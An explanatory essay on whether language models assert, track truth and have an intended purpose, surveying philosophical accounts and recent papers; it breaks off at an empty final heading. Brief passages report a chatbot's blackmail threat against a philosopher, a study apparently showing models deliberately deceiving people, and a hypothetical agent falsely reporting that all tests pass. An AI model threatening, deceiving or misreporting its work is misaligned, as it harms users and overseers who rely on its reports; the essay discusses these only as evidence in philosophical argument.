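# Whether language models make assertions, whether their answers track the truth, and what their "intended purpose" is

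## Assertion, text prediction and truth-tracking explained

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and people ask them factual questions much as they would consult an encyclopedia or a well-read friend. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" and the chatbot returns "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The sentence is true, but it is much less clear whether the chatbot has asserted it.

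When a chatbot outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", one question is whether anybody has asserted this, meaning put it forward as true, as a geography teacher would in class. Another is whether the chatbot produced the sentence because Canberra is the capital or would have produced it anyway. A third is what the chatbot is for. A company can offer the same underlying model as a reference tool, a writing aid or a fictional companion, and a fictional companion's answer may not be meant to inform anyone.

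Whether a language model makes assertions is a separate question from whether its answers track the truth, though people easily confuse the two. A model's answers could be informative even if it cannot assert anything, just as a thermometer helps people decide what to wear without asserting the temperature. Nor does the dependability of the answers show that the model is asserting them. Assertion doesn't require reliability either, since a compulsive liar makes assertions that are often false.

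Users treat a chatbot's answers as though someone had told them something. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that when a chatbot answers "The capital of France is Paris", people plan trips and draw inferences based on the answer, and the chatbot adjusts when they correct it. In Leighton's view, whether the chatbot has said something depends on which theory of language one uses.

### Speech acts

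J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded the general theory of speech acts, distinguished several things a speaker does at once. Suppose someone on a lakeshore calls to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." The speaker performs a locutionary act by uttering English words with a certain meaning, and in uttering them also performs an illocutionary act, warning the skater. If the warning frightens the skater, the speaker has also performed a perlocutionary act, which depends on how the hearer reacts. Asserting, like warning, promising and asking, is an illocutionary act.

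A speaker can use the same words to perform different illocutionary acts. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of a person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The speaker understands the sentence, which is meaningful and true, but has asserted nothing about Chad.

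A puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore shows how asserting a sentence differs from merely saying it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people are often unaware that it is raining, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Moore's explanation was that a person who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence denies what the first half implied. If Moore is right, the sentence should no longer seem odd when the speaker is only reading it aloud.

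In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judgements of 12 language models follow this pattern. They asked each model whether what a character called Robin said made sense. In one version, Robin sincerely stated a sentence of Moore's type. In the other, Robin read the first half from a worksheet and added the second half as a comment, as a teacher had asked. The share of "yes" answers was on average 53 percentage points higher in the worksheet version when the models reasoned before answering, and 40 points higher when they did not. For ordinary coherent sentences, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, so the classroom setting alone does not explain the change.

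The models' judgements are thus sensitive to the difference between asserting something and reading it out. But the models were judging somebody else's speech, so the result leaves open whether a model asserts anything itself. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that the models reached their judgements by working out what Robin believes. In their written reasoning, the models tended to apply a remembered rule about the paradox, and some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

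### What it takes to assert something

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main answers to the question of what assertion is. One identifies assertion by its grammatical form, the declarative sentence. On that view, the Canberra sentence would easily count as an assertion. But actors and jokers use declarative sentences too, and the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no conventional sign could mark a sentence as really asserted, because actors and jokers would start using that sign as well. The accounts that matter most in the dispute over chatbots therefore focus on the speaker or the speaker's dealings with other people rather than on grammar.

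The oldest account of assertion treats it as the expression of a belief. Liars are a problem for this account because they assert things they do not believe. Davidson and Max Black answered that the speaker represents herself as believing what she says, which a liar does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* points out that "represents" is hard to define here, since an actor on stage also represents himself, in some sense, as believing his lines, and the audience does not take him to believe them. Even so, the account seems to require a speaker capable of belief. A liar meets this requirement because he could have believed the claim, even though he doesn't.

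Paul Grice analysed what it is to mean something by an utterance in terms of the effect the speaker intends to have on the hearer, and his analysis converts easily into a definition of assertion. A speaker asserts p if the speaker intends (i) to make a hearer believe p, (ii) to have the hearer recognise this intention, and (iii) to have the hearer believe p at least partly because of that recognition. In Leighton's illustration, a person who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre to get everyone out meets these conditions, while a person who blurts it out because of a nervous tic does not, even if the crowd reacts the same way.

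This requires a lot of speakers. Leighton doubts that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has intentions about whether others recognize her intentions. A suspect who keeps repeating a denial with no hope that the police will believe it lacks even the first intention, yet it would be strange to say the suspect isn't asserting anything.

Robert Stalnaker models assertion by its effect on a conversation. The participants take some propositions for granted, which are their common ground, and Stalnaker represents this as the set of possible worlds in which all those propositions are true. Someone who asserts that Canberra is Australia's capital proposes adding that proposition to the common ground. If nobody objects, the set no longer includes worlds in which Sydney is the capital. Asserting what everyone already presupposes is therefore pointless, because it removes no worlds,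 and asserting what contradicts the common ground is self-defeating, because it would remove them all. The model does not by itself distinguish assertion from supposing something for the sake of argument, which changes the common ground in the same way. The participants need only accept the addition for the purposes of the conversation, not believe it.

Robert Brandom argues that whoever asserts something takes on a commitment to defend it against legitimate challenges and gives hearers a licence to claim whatever follows from it. Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that philosophers have used "commitment" to mean two things. The first is accountability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim turns out false. The second is a responsibility to respond when someone asks "How do you know?" or "Is that true?"

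Marsili describes cases in which a speaker can be blamed if a claim is false but has no duty to defend it, or the reverse. A man at a dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together", while knowing that one is stuck at the office and the other was never invited. His companions may blame him for misleading them, but he doesn't have to answer "How do you know?", because he offered only a guess. Someone who agrees to defend an outrageous thesis for the sake of debate has a duty to argue for it but won't be blamed if it is false.

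For Marsili, asserting a claim means taking on both burdens and also presenting the claim as true. The last requirement answers Peter Pagin's objection that a person could say "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" and accept every burden that follows without claiming that Socrates never existed. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, adds a condition on commitment that is awkward for machines: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment."

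Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert p only if one knows p. The rule applies even to speakers who break it. Reinikainen, in *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion*, gives the example of a liar who asserts something while knowing it is false. In support of the rule, Williamson observed that "Your ticket did not win" sounds wrong from someone who knows only the odds of the lottery, however small the chance of winning, and that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to most claims.

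Critics find the knowledge rule too strict. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Her claim is false, so she did not know it, but it is hard to see what else she should have said. Some critics therefore require only that the speaker be justified in the claim, or merely believe it; others require only that the claim be true. When experimenters presented such stories to ordinary speakers, early results favoured knowledge and later ones favoured justification. The conflict seems to arise partly because the first experiments asked whether the character "should" make the claim, which participants could take as asking what would serve the character's aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies shift the balance of evidence towards justification without settling the matter.

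For a chatbot, the more pressing issue is what would make any such rule apply to it. A pebble that happens to roll diagonally across a chessboard has not made a bishop's move. Williams and Bayne list the candidate conditions: the speaker understands the rule, intentionally submits to it, or can be sanctioned by others for breaking it.

| Account | What the speaker does | What the speaker needs |
|---|---|---|
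| Belief (Frege, Davidson) | Expresses a belief, or represents itself as having one | The capacity to believe and disbelieve |
| Intention (Grice) | Tries to produce a belief through the hearer's recognition of that aim | Intentions about other minds |
| Common ground (Stalnaker) | Proposes an addition to what the conversation takes for granted | A grasp of what the participants already accept |
| Commitment (Brandom, Marsili) | Takes on liability for falsehood and a duty to meet challenges | The ability to answer for a claim and to bear the consequences |
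| Norm (Williamson) | Makes a claim to which the rule "only if one knows it" applies | Whatever puts the rule in force, such as understanding it or being open to sanction |

Beliefs and intentions are states of the speaker, whereas commitments depend at least partly on how a community treats the speaker. Two people can therefore agree on every detail of how a chatbot works and still disagree about whether it makes assertions. Leighton thinks this is the usual situation, and that most parties accept much the same facts about how chatbots function.

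### How a chatbot comes to produce an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), shows how this process can answer questions. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and signals that an answer comes next, the most likely next token may well be "Charles". Once "Charles" has been added, the most likely next token is "Darwin".

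The probabilities come in the first instance from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous corpus, much of it text from the web, and at every position they compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single position comes to

loss = −log p(actual next token)

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Developers average this quantity over many positions, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to bring the average down.

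Suppose a page contains the words "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and each city name is one token. At "is", a half-trained model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If further training raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

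If another page makes the common mistake and has "Sydney" in that place, the loss is −log p("Sydney"), and the adjustment raises the probability of "Sydney" instead. The formula has no term for which city is the capital. If nine in ten pages with the same lead-up say "Canberra" and one in ten says "Sydney", the average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives the two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gave them 0.99 and 0.01 would be closer to the truth about Australia but have a higher loss, about 0.47.

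Real text usually contains more clues than this. A careful atlas and a careless travel blog differ in many ways besides the capital they name, so a model can learn to predict each differently. Learning facts also helps a model predict text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is 2", where the surest way to predict the last token is to have learned some arithmetic.

The method of picking tokens also affects the answer. A program that samples straight from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 will produce "Sydney" one time in ten. Most systems can sharpen the distribution with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model would produce "Sydney" about once in eighty attempts.

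Pretraining produces what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, this base model might answer it or might add five more questions, as if continuing a quiz sheet. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss formula as before. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, usually have people mark the better one, and train the model towards the preferred kind. This second stage rewards raters' approval, which may or may not coincide with accuracy, rather than a match with existing text. For mathematics and programming, developers can also have a computer check the answers and reward the correct ones.

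Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that all a model does is predict tokens, on the grounds that pretraining minimises prediction error. This conclusion leaves out later training, and reaching it means treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system can do. Later training can also affect whether a model makes assertions. Butlin and Viebahn hold in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. They think a model with only pretraining fails this requirement, but some models with suitable later training meet it.

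A chatbot's operator normally places a hidden text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. The operator might use it to tell the model to act as a knowledgeable assistant and answer correctly, or only to fix the grammar of any text it receives. The weights are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell what a chatbot is for by looking at the model alone.

Many chatbots can also search the web, look up documents or run code, and the surrounding program adds the results to the text that the model is continuing. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model with fixed weights and no search would keep producing "Canberra", because no news of the move could reach it. With search, a report of the move could enter the text and change the answer. For this reason, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) assesses the model together with its records, tools and checkers.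 A model working from text alone can inherit the effects of corrections that people made before training, but a new discrepancy between the answer and the facts can affect the answer only through a live connection.

### Truth-tracking, and how it differs from truth and assertion

A system tracks the truth about p in the strict sense if it says p when p is true and would not say p if p were false. This definition comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In the loose sense, a system tracks the truth if its answers are right because of some dependable link to the facts.

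Reynolds uses the term in a modest sense close to the second, and illustrates it with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The sentence may come from a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and reference standards that would expose a mistake. It may also come from a language model that has no access to the sample and produces the number because numbers like it are common in laboratory reports. The same conditions make the sentence true or false in both cases, but the lead in the sample influences the number only in the laboratory test.

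Assertion, truth-tracking and purpose are also separate in much simpler devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a café clock that has been stuck at 4.35 for days. A customer who happens to look up at 4.35 and tells a friend the time makes a true assertion. But the clock would have shown 4.35 at noon too, so neither the clock nor the customer relying on it was tracking the time. The clock's purpose is still to tell the time, even though it is broken.

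A working thermometer is nearly the opposite case. It shows 21 degrees in a room at 21 degrees and would have shown 15 if the room had been at 15, so it tracks the temperature in the strict sense, at least within its range. It asserts nothing on any of the accounts in the table, because it has no beliefs or intentions and no obligation to defend its readings. It would be just as accurate if a shopkeeper sold it as an ornament.

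A quiz contestant who doesn't know the capital of Australia might pick a city at random and say, without hedging, "It's Canberra." The answer is true, and on a commitment account it is an assertion, because the quizmaster is entitled to ask how the contestant knows and expect a reply. If the contestant had said "I guess it's Canberra", the quizmaster could expect much less, and on Marsili's definition the contestant would not have asserted it. The hedge changes the speech act, but the answer is correct by luck in both cases.

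## The view that language models cannot assert

A quiz contestant who says "It's Canberra" means something by the words, knows that the quizmaster is listening, and loses points if the answer is wrong. Philosophers who deny that language models make assertions think at least one of these conditions is missing when a chatbot produces the same sentence. They disagree about which one, so a reader who rejects one argument may still accept another.

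### Whether the words mean anything

If a chatbot's sentences have no meaning, the chatbot has nothing to assert. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend this view with a short argument:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
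3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument that intentions matter with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she is talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had good reason to interpret it differently. Intentions also seem to determine whose glasses are meant in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds or with people in general.

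The argument so far shows only that intentions select among meanings a word already has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further. They point out that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and that infinitely many possible languages could give them different meanings. A community's conventions narrow this down, but a speaker still has to pick out one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

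The intentions need not be conscious, since children use words well without a concept of convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which show up in how a person's concepts guide what they say. Sita, for example, associates two concepts with the word "bat", and the one in the thought that led her to speak determines what she meant.

They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit attitudes. A program splits text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and often aren't units of meaning, and replaces each with a number. Nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words, and engineers use the same kind of network on protein sequences. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens go together. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University,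 she remembers facts about the F train and reports them. They argue that a model has no such memories to consult and that, because it picks tokens partly at random, it may give an incompatible answer the next time.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning is intended. This is true of the vector the model starts with, but each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" in a passage about caves end up different from those in a passage about cricket. That gives the model something a little like Sita's two concepts. Their point about training also comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because a system trained to predict tokens may represent more than token statistics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still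 say that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. But so does any pattern of firing neurons, and they would need to explain what connects Sita's concepts to bats that could not also connect a model's states to bats.

If chatbot answers are meaningless, it may seem odd that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the answers to a trail in the sand that an ant accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by automatically reads the sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning". Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading is relevant to the question and likely to teach the user anything. A user who thought of cricket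 bats would learn nothing about mammals, but on this view would not have misunderstood the chatbot, because there was nothing to understand. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from a similar puzzle. Widely accepted theories imply that chatbot outputs are meaningless, yet it can be more rational to trust those outputs than to trust other people.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a word's history can give it meaning. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt it, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Models also get their words from such people, through texts full of "forms with particular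 histories of meaningful use".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention. Saul Kripke, who helped found the theory behind this reply, said that someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention would be very slight, roughly to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that belonging to a community doesn't settle which kind of bat someone means. This objection is fair for "bat" but much weaker for "Canberra", which is hardly ambiguous.

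In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that current theories of assertion are too centred on human beings. They propose an account without intentions, in which a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share, as a counterexample. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then on their account a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

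Another reply, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Pepp and to Lederman and Mahowald, compares models with copying devices. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Models do not copy whole texts, but Lederman and Mahowald think their outputs inherit meaning because the models are causally sensitive to whether people could understand the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But the example seems to show only that the model is insensitive to which meanings the words have. It may still be sensitive to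 whether they have any, since that community would understand the outputs as well as English speakers do.

The replies are strongest for ordinary names and plain factual sentences, which are also what people most often want from a reference tool. But even if they succeed, they show only that a chatbot's sentences have meaning, not that the chatbot asserts anything. A person testing a microphone can say a meaningful sentence without asserting it.

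### Whether the speaker has to respect the listener

Suppose an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight is boarding at another gate, and the next day a computer makes the same announcement. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why the employee's announcement would be an assertion and the computer's would not. The message has the same function in both cases, and passengers experience it the same way and get knowledge from it for the same reason. One could object that the computer makes only a "quasi-assertion" because it has no beliefs or intentions, but if passengers learn about the gate in the same way, this may be only a disagreement about what to call the announcement.

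Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, agrees that the important issue is how listeners get knowledge, but denies that they get it in the same way from a language model. Almotahari uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which one person gives another their word as part of a shared inquiry. The argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
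2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that paradigmatically successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari adapts the idea of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means being disposed to give it proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer can respect an opponent's left hook in this sense. Having discursive respect for someone means giving proper weight to what they want from the conversation. If they have asked a question, this usually means trying to give a relevant, informative and true answer. Grice thought rational conversation depended on this kind of cooperation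 and compared it to a loose contract. Almotahari gives the example of a man who asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help and, when they say yes, replies that he was just curious and wishes them luck.

Almotahari argues from fairness that models lack discursive respect. When two people cooperate and one respects the other's goals, the other ought to do the same, and is otherwise "mooching". So if a language model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it some in return. But users don't owe a chatbot an apology for closing the browser tab while it is still answering, as they would owe a friend for walking away while the friend was mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog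 even though they know it isn't a dog.

Almotahari suggests that a speaker is owed this kind of respect only if they are vulnerable in a particular way. Dismissive treatment can make a person feel small, and if the feeling is bad enough, it may amount to harm. Almotahari thinks present models cannot suffer this harm.

The steps about transmitting knowledge concern cases in which assertion works as it should. Liars also assert things, but they do so by pretending to be cooperative. Very young children can pass on knowledge without being cooperative speakers in Grice's sense, though Almotahari would say that they do not assert anything in this special sense of the word. If listeners find out that a speaker did not care about getting things right for them, the speaker's word no longer gives them a good reason to believe the claim, though they may have other evidence that what the speaker said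 is reliable. Almotahari therefore replies to Freiman and Miller that passengers can rely on the employee's word, while a language model can at best be a reliable signal, like a clock or a monkey's alarm call.

Almotahari makes an exception for an employee who gives the announcement mindlessly, as a robot might. This exception is large because gate announcements are among the most scripted things people say. Freiman and Miller may therefore be able to keep their example, while Almotahari's contrast applies better to a doctor explaining a diagnosis.

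The fairness argument has a gap as well. Almotahari allows that respect need not create a duty to return it when the partners are unequal. When an adult talks with a small child, for example, the adult is responsible for making the conversation work. A chatbot helping a confused beginner with tax rules may be the more capable partner, and then the fact that the beginner has no duty towards it would not show that it lacked respect for the beginner. Almotahari could reply that such exchanges are not conversations in Grice's full sense, but then many conversations between human experts and beginners might not be either.

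Almotahari also doubts that models understand sentences, on the grounds that they cannot speak cooperatively. Someone who understands winning in chess knows which final positions count as wins, but also knows that players aim for those positions, and chooses their own moves accordingly. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought truth was related to assertion much as winning is related to playing chess. Almotahari argues that if models can't regulate what they say by aiming at truth for a listener's sake, they do not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. Their grasp of meaning would then be in doubt even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about how names refer.

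### Whether a speaker needs a theory of mind

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), grants that a model can produce "It is raining" and that the sentence has its ordinary conventional meaning. Tiehen also takes no position on whether models have intentions. The argument, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, is that they cannot have intentions about other minds:

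1. No system can learn what causes what from purely statistical data unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.
2. Language models learn from such data without such assumptions, so they do not understand causation.
3. A theory of mind, which is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, is a theory about causes.
4. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concept of belief or intention.
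5. Speech acts require intentions about other people's mental states.
6. So language models cannot perform speech acts.

The claim about statistical data comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on days in the month after a prayer for rain in the local church. In symbols, P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain). Prayer might cause rain. The economists who studied the records believe instead that drought leads people to pray and also tends to come before rain. Both explanations fit the correlation, but they imply different chances of rain if someone decided to pray regardless of the weather. Pearl writes that probability as P(rain | do(prayer)). If the economists are right, it is no higher than P(rain), but no amount of data on when people prayed and when it rained can by itself show whether they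 are right.

Tiehen connects causation with the mind by imagining a simple theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard the words "pain" and "anxiety" could learn their meanings from their places in this chain, but only if they already understood "causes". To assert something in Grice's sense, a speaker needs intentions about what a hearer believes and recognises. Some philosophers would accept an "objective" in place of an intention for a machine, but Tiehen replies that the objective would still have to be about somebody's beliefs.

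Language models do well on tests of theory of mind, and Tiehen admits that these results would "demolish" the argument if taken at face value. A Microsoft team gave GPT-4 a story in which Alice puts a file in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look where she had put it. In tests by Michal Kosinski in 2023, GPT-4 performed as well as six-year-olds, who clearly assert things. Winnie Street and colleagues used sixth-order questions, which ask what one person believes another wants a third to think, and so on through six levels. GPT-4 got 93% of them right, compared with 82% for adults.

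Tiehen proposes that models pass the tests in a different way from people, an argument that does not rely on the suspicion that models had seen the tests in training. A child cannot see another child's pain and has to infer it as the hidden cause of crying. But in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the words "pain" and "crying" both appear in the text, so a model can learn how they go together without inferring any hidden causes.

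To support this explanation, Tiehen argues that a model with a theory of mind would use it all the time, pleading, threatening, bargaining and lying to get what it wanted, but finds little evidence that models do this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a threat to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 but did not follow it up. Tiehen says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far better evidence of a theory of mind than test scores, and mentions a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues that seems to show models deliberately deceiving people.

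This behavioural argument is weak. The model behaviour Tiehen discusses dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is little evidence about the agents of 2026. Developers also train chatbots not to threaten or manipulate people, so a model with an excellent theory of mind might still do neither.

The claim that models learn only from correlations also fits pretraining better than later training. When developers run a program that a model wrote and reward the model if the program works, the model is acting and getting information about the consequences. The same is true when it writes answers and people rate them. Even pretraining texts contain many reports of experiments, whose results are evidence about causes. Pearl's point about purely observational data therefore cannot show that models lack a causal theory of other minds, though none of this proves that they have one.

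Tiehen acknowledges that one can also dispute whether a speaker must have intentions about other minds. If asserting something only means expressing a belief, a speaker may be able to do it without having the concept of belief.

### Whether a model can be held to the rules

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn treat assertion as a social practice governed by norms, rather than building their argument on Grice's intentions. They set two requirements for taking part. An asserter must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning outputs that are supposed to describe how things are, and it must be open to sanction by the agents it interacts with. They conclude that even models that developers have tuned for correctness are not open to sanction.

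On a common view, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because that explains why animals have them. If a model with only pretraining names Sydney as Australia's capital as often as its training texts do, it is doing what its training shaped it to do. The false answer is not a malfunction, so Butlin and Viebahn think such a model's outputs lack descriptive functions.

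Developers who tune a model for correctness reward "Canberra" and discourage "Sydney" because Canberra is Australia's capital. They may also tune the model for groundedness, meaning that its sources support its answers. "Sydney" then fails the standard used to tune the model. Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots partly because their outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots still exist.

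This reasoning depends on the premise that an output gets its function from its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends an alternative in the related debate about what a model's internal states represent. If functions could come from what a system does now, there might be a stronger case than Butlin and Viebahn allow that a pretrained model that reliably answered questions would produce descriptive outputs.

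Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn's account of sanction has three parts. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this, because human ratings shape them during training. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot.

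They support this last part of the account with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for users to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users are tracking its credibility, and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that they are punishing it or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn think the thermometer lacks interests. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

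#### Systems of 2026

Training on checkable answers makes it more plausible that a model's outputs have descriptive functions. When a computer checks a model's solution to an equation and rewards it only if it is right, correctness helps shape the model. This effect is clearest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check. What a model says about medieval trade may still depend more on what human raters liked. The same chatbot's outputs could therefore have descriptive functions on some topics but not others. Butlin and Viebahn already allow that some tuned models may meet this requirement, so the newer training extends their verdict without overturning it.

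Memory makes a model more sensitive to its reputation with particular people. In Butlin and Viebahn's account, that sensitivity comes from training, where the raters usually don't know the people who later use the system. Underwood's *The marionette theater of AI* describes "stateful" agents on social media that make plans and take notes to remember people, although they sometimes forget to do so. Such an agent could note that a user caught it inventing a reference and check its references more carefully the next time they talked. The thermometer can't do this, because it works the same way for every user.

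It is harder to say whether this agent has anything to lose. Suppose it spends two days repairing a company's software and reports that all the tests pass. The company finds that they don't and revokes the agent's access. The agent can no longer reach its goal, and it may behave in ways that make this less likely to happen again. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal penalties for AI agents, defines agents by their tendency to bring about particular states of affairs and attributes wants to them only in a behavioural sense. Wants of this kind would be enough for penalties to influence an agent, but they don't show that the penalties are bad for it.

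*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to some agents with memories. These agents store sentences about what they have observed and what they want, and the stored sentences directly affect what they do. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of mind, these sentences would count as beliefs and desires. Other theories are stricter, and some may imply that systems built so differently from humans have neither. If the agents do have desires, losing a user's trust could frustrate those desires, which would greatly weaken Butlin and Viebahn's reason for denying that anyone can sanction a chatbot.

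The verdict on sanction therefore depends on what "care about" means. If pursuing a goal flexibly is enough, some agents of 2026 care about things and could be open to sanction. But by that standard a chess program might care about its king, and a sufficiently elaborate thermometer would seem to care about its calibration. Butlin and Viebahn meant the thermometer example to exclude such cases. On their understanding, memory and long tasks make agents more responsive to criticism but don't make criticism bad for them, so their verdict on sanction holds unless there is separate evidence that the agents have interests.

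### Which arguments would exclude any machine

None of the four arguments rules out assertion by every possible machine. Tiehen follows Pearl in allowing that an AI system could understand causes if engineers built causal assumptions into it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections concern how current models process text and learn from it, so they might not apply to a machine that spoke from concepts of its own. Almotahari limits the conclusion to present-day models and says the same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion about models with the right kind of vulnerability. Butlin and Viebahn would have to reconsider their conclusion if a system turned out to be conscious or to care about something.

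Ordinary progress in AI could meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Engineers can give models better data about causes or change how the models process language. But making a model more accurate would not make it vulnerable or give it interests, and the arguments of Almotahari and of Butlin and Viebahn would still apply to a chatbot that was never wrong.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues more broadly that no system based on optimisation can respond to norms, however it behaves. It compares such a system to a courtroom recording, which can contain the same words as a witness's testimony but isn't governed by the rules of testimony. Unlike a recording, however, a chatbot can at least produce text that answers follow-up questions and withdraws claims. The paper replies that the chatbot's resemblance to a witness breaks down under adversarial pressure, in unfamiliar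 situations and when objectives conflict. Such failures are evidence about the systems researchers have tested, but they don't by themselves show that no system of this type could do better.

John Searle's Chinese Room argument would exclude even more systems. Searle held that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that understanding requires consciousness. If Searle is right and assertion requires understanding, no computer could assert anything merely by running a program, whatever its training, memory or accuracy.

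## The view that they assert, or do something close to it

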